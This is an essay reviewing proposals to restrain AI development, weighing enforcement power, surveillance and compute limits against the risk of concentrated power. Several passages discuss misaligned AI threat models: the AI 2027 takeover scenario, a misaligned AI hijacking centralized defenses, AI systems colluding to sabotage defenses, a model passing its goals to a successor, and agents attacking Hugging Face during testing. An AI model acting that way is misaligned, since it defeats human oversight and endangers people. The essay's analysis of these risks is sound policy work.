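- Anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

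Amodei also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and would treat some large-scale surveillance, propaganda and offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. This would also protect foreigners, and the off switch could too. But Amodei proposes no court to try such crimes, and most of the other limits apply only at home.

Supporters of a coalition respond to this imbalance by arguing that the alternative would be worse for foreigners too. Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the most likely source of AI-enabled totalitarianism, and notes that the Chinese people, who would probably suffer most from it, have no say in what their government does. This argument is persuasive if the choice is between a dominant coalition and a dominant dictatorship, but less so if China would be content to control its own territory. Aschenbrenner admits to not knowing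 what the Party intends.

Even on Amodei's terms, the coalition could do more for the countries it polices. The right to equally capable AI, for example, would come from American administrative law or the Constitution. A foreign government that the coalition accused of running a forbidden project would have no such right, even though it might have only days to disprove the accusation.

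## The case against building the enforcement apparatus

Supporters of a treaty and supporters of a coalition disagree about who should have the power to stop AI projects, while other writers would rather nobody had it. They think a system that could find and shut down forbidden AI anywhere might be as dangerous as the AI it was meant to stop, and that societies can protect themselves without such a system. Most of them take the dangers of advanced AI seriously, and some would accept a few limits on hardware.

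### Access to AI becomes the prize

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a proposal to license the developers of the most advanced models. Many of the proposal's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

Howard argues that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can't guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee has to let the public use the model only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. But people inside the company would still have the full model and could use it for anything, including building the next one, so their advantage over everyone else would grow.

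Anyone who wanted power would then want full access. A model is a list of numbers that a thief can copy, so some people would try hacking, bribery or blackmail. Others would look for senior jobs at the companies that had the models or at the agencies that licensed them. Howard thinks the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. Control of an enforcement system would be even more valuable, because its operator could both use the strongest AI and stop competitors from building their own.

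The danger exists even if good people are in charge at the start. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) describes many leaders of today's top AI companies as thoughtful and serious, but warns that an institution that controls access to the most advanced AI can come to see itself as the technology's governor.

Two claims in Howard's essay have aged badly. Howard argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it, so governments should regulate uses. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested by the company that made them. Howard also tells regulators that they have time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent. The argument about access does not depend on either claim. Howard says licensing would do little harm if AI's progress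 stalled, and that the real danger comes if AI proves as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) is mainly about what happens when AI does most of the work, so states and companies no longer need people and lose a reason to look after them. Drago and Laine think locking AI down is the most likely way to bring this about, because whoever controlled the only powerful AI would also control most of the economy and could ignore everyone else.

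Supporters of a lockdown usually present it as temporary. Drago and Laine compare this to Lenin's theory that a dictatorship would hold power only until the state withered away. In practice, the dictatorship gave Stalin the means to rule by terror, and the state had no incentive to dissolve itself. They also cite the historian Robert Higgs, who argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* that governments gain powers in a crisis and tend to keep them. Drago and Laine expect voters and politicians to reject centralized control of AI until it causes a catastrophe, and then to accept it quickly.

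In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that controls on AI might also have to keep growing. They criticize "nonproliferation", policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and training gets cheaper every year, so a government would have to watch more and more people to keep such models rare.

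Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), compares this with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. That bottleneck has lasted, so governments have not had to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years. Chips are a bottleneck too, but algorithmic progress weakens it, which is why the MIRI draft would also restrict research. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would ban models that anyone can download or restrict where researchers can travel.

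Governments sometimes give powers back. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. The courts and the executive branch later undid most of this. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this episode with the expansion of the FBI's surveillance, which was partly a response to terrorist bombings that followed the invention of dynamite. Governments have also used surveillance data they already held for new purposes.

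Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Locked Down* (2026) that AI will be harder to free from government control than encryption was. Governments couldn't control encryption because it was too elusive, Leicht says, whereas AI depends on large data centers, expensive chips and investors who need the government's goodwill. A government could also use AI to keep control of AI, though it could not have used encryption to stop other people from encrypting. The government's best AI systems could watch for competitors, track chips and speed up its own research, so that its lead kept growing.

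Controls on AI could do lasting damage even if they are bound to leak, because each leak would give officials a reason to ask for more power. Leaky controls can hardly give one government a permanent monopoly, so Leicht's fear seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's. But if officials eventually got enough power to stop the leaks, the monopoly Leicht fears would become possible.

According to Leicht, this process has already begun in the United States. The government stopped Anthropic from giving more organizations access to a restricted model through Project Glasswing, which helps them secure their software. It asked OpenAI to delay a series of models. It also used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, and accepted the model's release only after long negotiations. Leicht expects officials to continue overreaching, give up some of the added power when people object,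 and keep the rest. Each step may address a real risk, so people may support every step even if they dislike where the steps are leading.

### What secrecy would hide

Once officials treat AI as a matter of national security, they can classify what they know about it. Leicht notes that the US government already plans to classify its decisions about which models count as frontier models. Intelligence agencies could then argue that only they understood the risks, and outsiders would not have the information to dispute this. After the Hugging Face attack, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, evaluated what had gone wrong. Leicht thinks many people would have felt much worse if an overconfident intelligence agency had done the evaluation.

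This matters even more for an agency that can shut companies down. Its staff might ignore violations by a favored company, or disable a site because of a mistake, and then classify the evidence. Secrecy could also make AI less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if only a few companies may build advanced models, only their employees can study those models in depth. If much of the economy also relied on the same few models, a single flaw could affect all of it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

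Leicht doesn't expect to stop the US government from taking more control, because the security case for it is too strong. The essay instead recommends dividing that control. Civilian agencies should stay involved, Congress should legislate before the next crisis, and outside evaluators should become better at testing models than the National Security Agency. Leicht also wants protection for whistleblowers and an independent body to investigate accidents. These measures would make abuse easier to discover, but Leicht admits that a determined enough government could overcome them.

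### Defending everyone instead

The critics' main alternative is to build defenses that make attacks fail. If a new virus could not spread and an intruder could not get into a power station, governments would have much less need to know who was training which model. Drago and Laine conclude that people who care about liberty should be the strongest supporters of these defenses, because the defenses would remove the reason for a lockdown before a catastrophe made one popular.

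Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made this case in the most detail. He calls his program "d/acc", for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people, provided they don't give more power to a central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says that central authorities are often the source of the risk. One of his examples is the possibility that the Covid pandemic began with government-funded research. Another is that governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules, even though he thinks militaries are the most likely to build a disastrous superintelligence.

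Narayanan and Kapoor's plan includes broad access to AI because defenders need it too. For years, programmers have had free tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers can use these tools as well, but they say the tools have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better and can fix what they find. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to benefit defenders in the same way, with help for hospitals, schools and power grids as well as technology companies.

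Some of these defenses also need enforcement. Drago and Laine would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are, and would track purchases of dangerous biological materials, much as banks watch for money laundering. They would also ban research that makes pathogens more dangerous. But the people running this system would learn who was buying DNA, which is much less than they would learn from monitoring the world's computing.

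### What the defenses would have to achieve

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) tests the idea against *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread quietly until a chemical spray triggers them. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same.

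Buterin roughly estimates that better indoor air would cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they were infected by a factor of 3, and strengthening people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce spread 18-fold. Someone with measles infects about 15 people if nobody is immune, so with all three defenses they would infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. But Buterin puts the total reduction at 10- to 20-fold, and at the low end measles would still spread. An engineered virus could be worse. Buterin also concedes that the estimate does not cover tiny killer drones or "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

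In cybersecurity, developers would have to find the flaws in important software before attackers did. Buterin thinks this is achievable in the long run, because a developer with a good enough AI could find every flaw before releasing the software. Old software is harder to protect. Drago and Laine worry most about aging programs that control physical infrastructure and belong to organizations with little technical skill, and they suggest using AI to rewrite these programs.

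Even these defenses would not be enough by themselves. Buterin lists three further conditions:

- Local authorities would have to run physical security, without all depending on the same AI.
- The most powerful AI must not be able to hack everyone's defenses at once.
- It must not control information so completely that people stop wanting to defend themselves. To prevent this, Buterin wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and can warn them about manipulation.

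Even imperfect defenses could deter an AI or a government with a lot to lose. An AI that already held a powerful position, for example, might not risk an attack that was likely to fail, even partly. The defenses would do less to deter a terrorist.

Time may be the hardest condition to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor say that models anyone can download are at most months behind the best ones. They use this to argue that restrictions cause little delay, but it also means that hospitals and water companies would have only months to prepare for each new kind of attack. They admit that governments have done too little so far to strengthen defenses, partly because widespread defenses need laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They see some value in testing models before release, which could give defenders a head start.

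### If one misaligned system is enough

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers when protection is possible. But societies catch murderers because they can't put everyone in body armor. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence is similar, because the world might survive if some weaker systems were misaligned, but not if the strongest ones were.

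Wide access may not help with this, because the defenders would need AI they could trust. In *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so the personal AI meant to protect people from manipulation might not be on their side. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, adds in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that AI would also design the defenses. If the best systems were working together against people, they could prevent the most important defenses from being built, or make them fail. Having hundreds of AI companies might not prevent this if they all trained their models in similar ways.

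Attack could also outpace defense even if no AI is misaligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions caused by chatbots before the delusions appeared. Buterin accepts that relying on broad access alone is dangerous when attacking is easier than defending, because either there is a catastrophe or someone offers to protect everyone and never gives up power.

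Tom Davidson, whose work on AI-enabled coups makes him wary of any single project, argues that a trustworthy competitor could help even if it were behind, because taking over the world would require factories, robots and other physical infrastructure that take years to build. A competitor six months behind might therefore catch up in time. Davidson also suggests asking human experts to list the most promising defenses. If the AI's own list left out good ideas, its developers would have a reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo fears that six months would be too long, and that developers would explain away the missing ideas.

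Drago and Laine say that their position depends on the speed of AI progress. If AI could improve itself extremely fast, they would want to minimize the chance that anyone created a rogue system. If progress were slower, a rogue AI would have more trouble taking over a world where many others had capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the premise and call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect systems to fail in minor roles before anyone trusts them with important ones. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this expectation, since the failure came during testing, but the damage still spread outside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that making AI widely available could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

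The critics' best answer is that the enforcers' own AI could also be misaligned. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could take over a centralized defense system and use it to attack. If the enforcers had the strongest AI and it was misaligned, it would already have access to the world's data centers and the tools to disable any competitor. Enforcement reduces the number of systems that could cause a catastrophe, but it makes it much more important that the enforcers' own AI is trustworthy.

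Kokotajlo agrees that building one dominant AI is dangerous, and prefers international coordination. Buterin also favors slowing down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty that covers the most advanced hardware and applies equally to everyone. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large data centers. Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin pushes back on Bernie Sanders* reports that Buterin replied that governments should prepare an emergency "pause button" instead. In the version Buterin had described that January, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. A pause could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Buterin calls this a stopgap, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today.

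Every industrial AI chip would need the same signatures from three bodies to keep running, so nobody could use a pause to punish one company or exempt one army. The three bodies would not need to inspect anyone's code or decide who had broken a rule. But any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign.

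## The view that the danger depends on the form of restraint

Most kinds of restraint, unlike Buterin's pause button, require someone to decide which projects are dangerous, and some kinds give whoever decides far more power than other kinds do. Carlsmith develops this view most fully in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the essay.

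Carlsmith wants companies and governments to be able to slow AI development if safety requires it, which he calls "building the brakes". He argues that refusing ever to slow down amounts to planning to die if survival turns out to require it. But concentration of power is his "most salient concern" about how restraint could do more harm than good. He adds that this and other drawbacks could eventually outweigh the benefits of the kinds of restraint actually available, even if a significant risk of misalignment remained. Scher and colleagues are much more willing to accept the powers that a halt would require.

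### From one cautious company to one dominant country

Carlsmith worries more about concentration of power when a form of restraint involves more parties and puts more of the AI itself under one authority.

A company that slows down alone gives nobody new power over anyone else. It can use up its lead over competitors by working on safety, or drop out of the race and fall behind. Neither achieves much if everyone else keeps going. But a company that races to build a lead, planning to slow down later, may gain a lot of power along the way.

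A neutral domestic regulator that builds no AI could slow every company in a country. Before taking a dangerous step, a company would have to submit a safety case, a detailed argument that the step is safe. Going ahead without the regulator's approval would be illegal. The companies could still compete and keep their secrets from each other. Carlsmith compares this to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without making any and doesn't require the country to have only one manufacturer.

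The comparison is partly a reply to the policy writer Dean Ball. As Carlsmith reads him, Ball suggests that restraint leads to centralized development because people have to build AI to learn how to make it safe. Carlsmith answers that aircraft makers also learn by building and testing, and the regulator doesn't have to do it for them. He grants that the power to say "stop" and "go" could itself be worrying, but says governments already have it over many other technologies.

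No existing body has the authority to overrule both the United States and China. One that did would resemble a world government, and Carlsmith is not sure that would be desirable even if it greatly reduced misalignment risk. Weaker international bodies have inspected nuclear sites and set standards for decades. But a body that restrained AI would have to keep two great powers from something both badly want, so he expects it to be more intrusive and to bring unprecedented risks of abuse.

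Carlsmith is most concerned about restraint that puts AI development into a single project or depends on one country's military supremacy. A single project would own the strongest AI and might also decide who else could build it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for such a project, includes "internal power grabs" among the crises the project should have detailed plans for. Carlsmith cites Amodei's entente strategy as an example of restraint that one side could impose on another, and he would worry about AI-powered military dominance even if a democratic coalition held it.

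### Why rivals would struggle to approve each other's work

A domestic regulator can review a company's secrets because the company has some reason to trust that its competitors won't see them. Suppose the United States and China set up a joint body to approve each new step in AI development. To check the safety case for an American system, the body's staff might need to know how the system works and how its developer trained it. Some of the staff would be Chinese, or might secretly work for China, so American officials would expect the information to leak immediately. If China also had a hidden AI project, the leak would speed it up and shorten the time the agreement could safely last.

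Scher and colleagues also list leaks as a drawback of their proposed halt. Their draft requires sharing inspectors' findings with both governments, which may be tolerable because the permitted training runs would be far smaller than those that produce the best models. Neither government would likely accept such sharing for its most advanced system.

Countries could avoid the problem by approving nothing, but Carlsmith doubts that they could stop all development for decades. He also wants researchers to use the time to study real AI systems, including with help from AI, and thinks governments are more likely to join an agreement that lets development resume. He therefore prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability, so someone has to keep giving approvals.

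This need for approval pushes international restraint toward the forms Carlsmith finds most dangerous. Rivals that merged their projects would have no secrets left to protect from each other. A dominant country could keep its secrets by approving its own projects and stopping everyone else's. Either way, the same body would both develop AI and regulate it. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted checks or a more neutral reviewer might offer an alternative, but has not worked out a solution.

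The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes a form of restraint in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo explains in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the plan has no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries would verify what those companies were doing. The companies would publish how they trained their models, so inspectors would have few secrets to steal and other companies could catch up.

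It may be hard to get governments to accept that openness. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would probably refuse to give China its algorithms and time to catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

Another critique, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. In the scenario, countries settle one dispute by asking what most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". One of the plan's authors replies that handling disputes case by case would still be much better than the status quo. That may be true, but this approach would give a small country accused of unsafe training little protection against a large one.

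### Two attempts to restrain with less power

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. Two American groups then tried to work out how to do this without creating too much new authority.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) offers four options for regulating American companies:

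- **A temporary stop.** Companies could use their compute only to serve customers with existing models.
- **Fixed shares of compute.** Companies might have to use at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish.
- **Older AI for AI research.** Companies could use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 percent a month.

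The publication rule is a clever way to limit officials' discretion. Safety research often overlaps with research that makes AI more capable, and a regulator would struggle to separate them. If a company had to publish the work, it would gain little from passing off capabilities research as safety research, because its competitors would get the results too.

The AI Futures Project says a government could not use compute limits to single out a company it disliked, because the limits would apply equally to every leading company. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but bribery would be easier to prove than bias in an assessor's estimate of risk. The project therefore considers a limit based on such estimates more vulnerable to "government malice".

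Yet it also argues that the risk limit would be the best option if a government could run it well. Fixed shares would gain most of their extra time while AI was still relatively weak, when time would be less valuable than it would be later. They would also do nothing specific if a company caught its model trying to pass the model's own goals on to its successor, whereas a risk limit would give the company a reason to withdraw the model. The risk limit therefore responds best to misalignment, but it also gives officials the most room for abuse.

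The aviation comparison is weakest on estimating risk. The AI Futures Project notes that the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Engineers can base such estimates on a long record of flights and failed parts, but no such record exists for AI takeovers. A company that disputed its risk score could therefore offer little more than another expert's opinion.

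Even fixed shares would not affect every company equally. A company with millions of customers might easily use 70 percent of its compute to serve them, while a research laboratory without a product would have to leave most of its chips idle. A government could choose the percentages to hurt a particular company, but it would have to do so openly, and the same percentages would hurt any other company with a similar business.

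The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants the government to prepare for pacing without yet committing to it. If AI research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to shift people and compute toward serving customers, safety research or protecting society. IFP says its 23 recommendations avoid creating "a new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused", for example by concentrating power in a few companies. IFP would give the government's AI testing center at least $84 million a year and a direct line to senior officials, but does not propose giving it the power to halt projects.

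Other parts of the plan are less modest. The testing center would place staff inside AI companies, and the Commerce Department would keep a register of AI chips. The CIA, NSA and FBI would gather more intelligence on Chinese AI executives, researchers and computer systems, and intelligence agencies would learn to monitor foreign compute without other countries' consent. The plan may pass a test about new regulators because it expands existing agencies, but it would still give one government much of what it needs to detect forbidden projects abroad.

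IFP also wants tighter export controls, which it thinks could help extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years. A longer lead would give the United States more time for safety and more leverage in negotiations, but it would also move the country closer to the dominant position that Carlsmith worries about.

IFP would fund technology that verifies how a data center uses its chips without revealing the center's secrets, to make international checks less intrusive. It estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on this. IFP wants the US government to help lead the work, though it admits that a US role could make other governments trust the results less.

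### When somebody seems to be cheating

If the suspected site in the opening example were in the United States, auditors with the same access as employees could check the company's explanation against its records. The AI Futures Project thinks that harsh penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough even without auditors. A company that refused to cooperate would face existing courts and police, so the government would not need a new way to attack data centers.

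A foreign government could expel the inspectors. Carlsmith expects that even a voluntary agreement may need the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes to back it up, and suggests that countries might deliberately build approved data centers where others could attack them. A country making that threat would have to remain able to carry it out even in years when nobody cheated. A cooperative agreement could therefore seem modest day to day while depending on much the same force as the MIRI draft's protective actions.

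Proposals for lighter regulation face a similar problem internationally. IFP says governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns. The AI Futures Project warns that, without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. Better verification technology could reduce the need for such measures, but it would have to be ready before an emergency.

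Domestic rules could also grow harsher. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) defends Plan A by comparing the plan's chip controls to American rules for drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. But it concedes that a less idealistic government might adopt the plan's ban on new models that anyone can download, which would concentrate power, without its requirement to publish algorithms, which would spread power.

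A commenter on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* thinks this would happen to almost any such plan, because the people carrying out a plan to share power could choose a similar one that lets them keep it, and would have good reason to. A defender of Plan A answers that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments sharing control would be much less dangerous than one dictator. The commenter's argument is too strong if courts, voters or rival governments can deter those in charge from dropping the safeguards. But it does suggest that legislators should make the safeguards take effect at the same time as the powers.

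The lack of a formal regulator doesn't prevent abuse either. The US government used export controls against Fable 5. A regulator with published standards might have acted more predictably, and Anthropic would have had clearer grounds for an appeal.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting dates on which the powers expire. Expiry dates would force governments to justify keeping the powers, but they could be dangerous in an international agreement. The AI Futures Project points out that compute would keep accumulating while countries limited AI development, so AI could advance extremely fast once the agreement ended. Officials would therefore have a strong safety argument for renewing their powers at each expiry date.

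## How much surveillance effective limits would need

Officials who kept renewing their powers might also have to expand them. A data center large enough to train a leading model is hard to hide, and an enforcer can learn a lot about it without monitoring anyone's private life. A better training method is harder to monitor, because one researcher can think of it and send it to a colleague in a message. Supporters of limits disagree about how long enforcers could monitor only data centers and not researchers.

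### What watching chips would collect

Under Aguirre's proposal, published by Keep The Future Human, an enforcer might collect little at first. A developer would report the compute behind any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP or ran faster than 10^18 FLOP per second. These reports would at first be quarterly good-faith estimates, and later the chips would prove the totals cryptographically. A developer could also prove that it had trained a model with a particular set of code and data. The chips would need security features like those in most modern phones, which accept only approved operating systems and can be made useless to a thief.

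Aguirre thinks monitoring could be limited to telemetry from the hardware, which would show where the chips were, which other chips they were connected to and how much computation they had done. This data would reveal almost nothing about anyone's politics or friends. Whoever ran the monitoring could still profit from it, because data from every large data center would show which company was about to finish a big new model.

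Telemetry may also not show whether a company is doing a forbidden training run or serving customers as usual, as in the opening example. Inspectors might then want the company's code and records, which contain far more information than they need to find out.

### What watching research would collect

An enforcer searching for forbidden research would have to examine researchers' drafts, code, messages and small experiments. The interviews and employment records in the MIRI draft would help to identify people worth watching, but would not show what they had discovered. Two colleagues who work out a new method over lunch leave no record unless somebody is listening. A researcher's inbox also contains medical appointments, complaints about the boss and opinions about the government, and a person or an AI system would have to read those messages to know that they were irrelevant.

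Carlsmith thinks a system able to rule out secret research with high confidence would be "extremely scary", and much scarier than one that monitors compute, even if AI helped to protect privacy. He is more hopeful about a government policing research within its own borders. Governments already ban some biological and chemical weapons research, and a serious threat of prosecution deters many people even if the police can't read everyone's mail. Checking another country's research is much harder. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for years, across many facilities, despite a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective means of verification.

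Compute monitoring would also detect some research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. As AI systems do more of the research, more of it will happen in data centers that an enforcer could already be monitoring. But the enforcer might have to read customers' requests to tell whether someone is asking a model to improve a training method or a payroll program. Automated research could therefore somewhat reduce surveillance of researchers while increasing surveillance of everyone else who uses AI.

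### How soon a hidden project could catch up

Whether enforcers need to watch research at all depends largely on how fast algorithms improve. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

Suppose the leading developer stops, and a hidden project has a tenth as much compute. The project can match the leader once its methods are ten times as efficient. That takes about 3.3 halvings of the compute required (2^3.3 ≈ 10), or about 27 months at 8 months per halving. A project with a hundredth of the compute needs twice as many halvings, so it catches up in about 53 months.

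*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), a later paper by Ho and colleagues, estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. That equals a halving every 4.6 months, slightly faster than the fast end of the earlier range.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's compute | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |
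| Halves every 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Halves every 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| Efficiency rises sixfold a year | 15 months | 31 months |

These figures assume that the hidden project starts with the leader's methods and that algorithms keep improving at the same rate during the halt. The second assumption is doubtful because the past rate reflects the work of thousands of people sharing results and running experiments on enormous numbers of chips. A secret team would have few of those people and little of that hardware. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a halt greatly reduces research and the compute available for it. At half the 8-month rate, the project with a tenth of the compute would need 53 months to catch up instead of 27. But he also warns that automated research could speed progress up, and a halt would leave existing AI systems available to do that research.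 At twice the 8-month rate, the same project would need 13 months.

Even a project that caught up with a halted leader might not be able to build something catastrophic. If a dangerous system would take ten times the leader's compute with today's methods, a project with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need methods a thousand times more efficient. Developing them would take 80 months at the 8-month rate and 46 months at the sixfold rate. Enforcers would therefore have more room for error if the halt began early than if it began when the leader was one step away from a dangerous system.

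### Why the limits would have to fall

A fixed limit on compute gives less protection every year. At the 8-month rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would be as productive after 53 months as a run of 10^27 is today. In Aguirre's plan, reporting begins at 10^25 and the cap is 10^27. To keep the original level of protection, a government would by then have to prohibit runs that it once only asked developers to report. At the sixfold rate, this would happen after 31 months.

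Lowering the limit from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP would bring many more people under surveillance. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in a year takes about 32,000 H100 chips working at full speed, and few organizations have that many. Reaching 10^25 takes about 320, or a few dozen servers, which many universities and mid-sized companies could house. Satellites would be little help in finding them. Enforcers would depend more on sales records, electricity use and informants, and would need to question many people who had done nothing wrong. Faster chips would make the forbidden clusters even smaller, and Aguirre accepts that compute might eventually stop being a useful measure of danger.

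Enforcers would also have to know how far to lower the compute limit as algorithms improved. If secret research were advancing faster than published research, enforcers could not detect this by measuring compute, and a limit based on published methods would be too high. Governments might then start secret research because they assumed their rivals were doing the same. Carlsmith worries that this would lead to a new race in algorithms even if countries kept to the agreement on chips.

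He nevertheless thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that compute controls alone would prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years. Those years would be the most valuable for safety research. But he considers the difficulty of policing algorithms a serious and perhaps fatal obstacle to a halt lasting decades. People who want a long halt therefore have to defend much more surveillance than people who want a short one, even if both would start with the same rules.

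### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

If dangerous AI eventually needed only common hardware, enforcers would face a problem that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

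Bostrom's main example is a world of "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. In the world he imagines, anyone could build one from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery, and governments could not collect all the glass. Punishment would deter most people, but he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion, would be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves.

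Governments would then need what Bostrom calls preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an attack. In one illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or dispatch the police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officers for abuse.

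Bostrom calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person a year, governments could monitor everyone in the world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. The system might also save money by preventing ordinary crime. The $140 price is hypothetical, but it illustrates that high costs may not prevent this kind of surveillance for long.

Bostrom also warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Strong global governance would add another danger, because if a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be nobody left outside it to show that another way was better. He discusses these downsides only briefly, partly because they are already well known, and warns readers not to conclude that the arguments against such a system are weak. The paper does not conclude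 whether the benefits would outweigh the downsides.

If one country's refusal to take part could let a catastrophe happen, the others would have a reason to make it watch its citizens too. Bostrom compares a state that rejected the necessary surveillance, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

The strongest AI systems still depend on scarce chips, so AI is not yet like the easy bomb. The danger also comes from a wider group than people who want to destroy the world, because someone can build a misaligned system while sincerely believing it is safe. But researchers and investors who hope to get rich have a lot to lose, and ordinary penalties should deter many of them. As long as the strongest systems need large data centers, Bostrom's argument gives little support to watching everyone. Even for biology, he suggests narrower measures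 where they would work, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

### What happened to Section 702 data

A government that collected researchers' messages to enforce AI limits could later search them for other reasons. For example, Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies, without a warrant, make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search the data for an American's name or email address.

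The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The center is an advocacy group that wants Congress to require a warrant for such searches. Congress passed milder reforms in April 2024. They required FBI staff to record their reasons for searching for an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, required the Justice Department to audit the searches, and banned most searches made only to find evidence of crime.

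The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) gives 57,094 for 2023 and 5,518 for 2024, so most of the fall came before or around the time of the reforms.

Compliance seemed to improve as well. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the judge reviewed audits of 19,364 searches and found that 171, or 0.9 percent, had broken the rules. The rate had been 4.2 percent in the audits the court discussed in April 2024. In one FBI division, 11.6 percent of searches still broke the rules.

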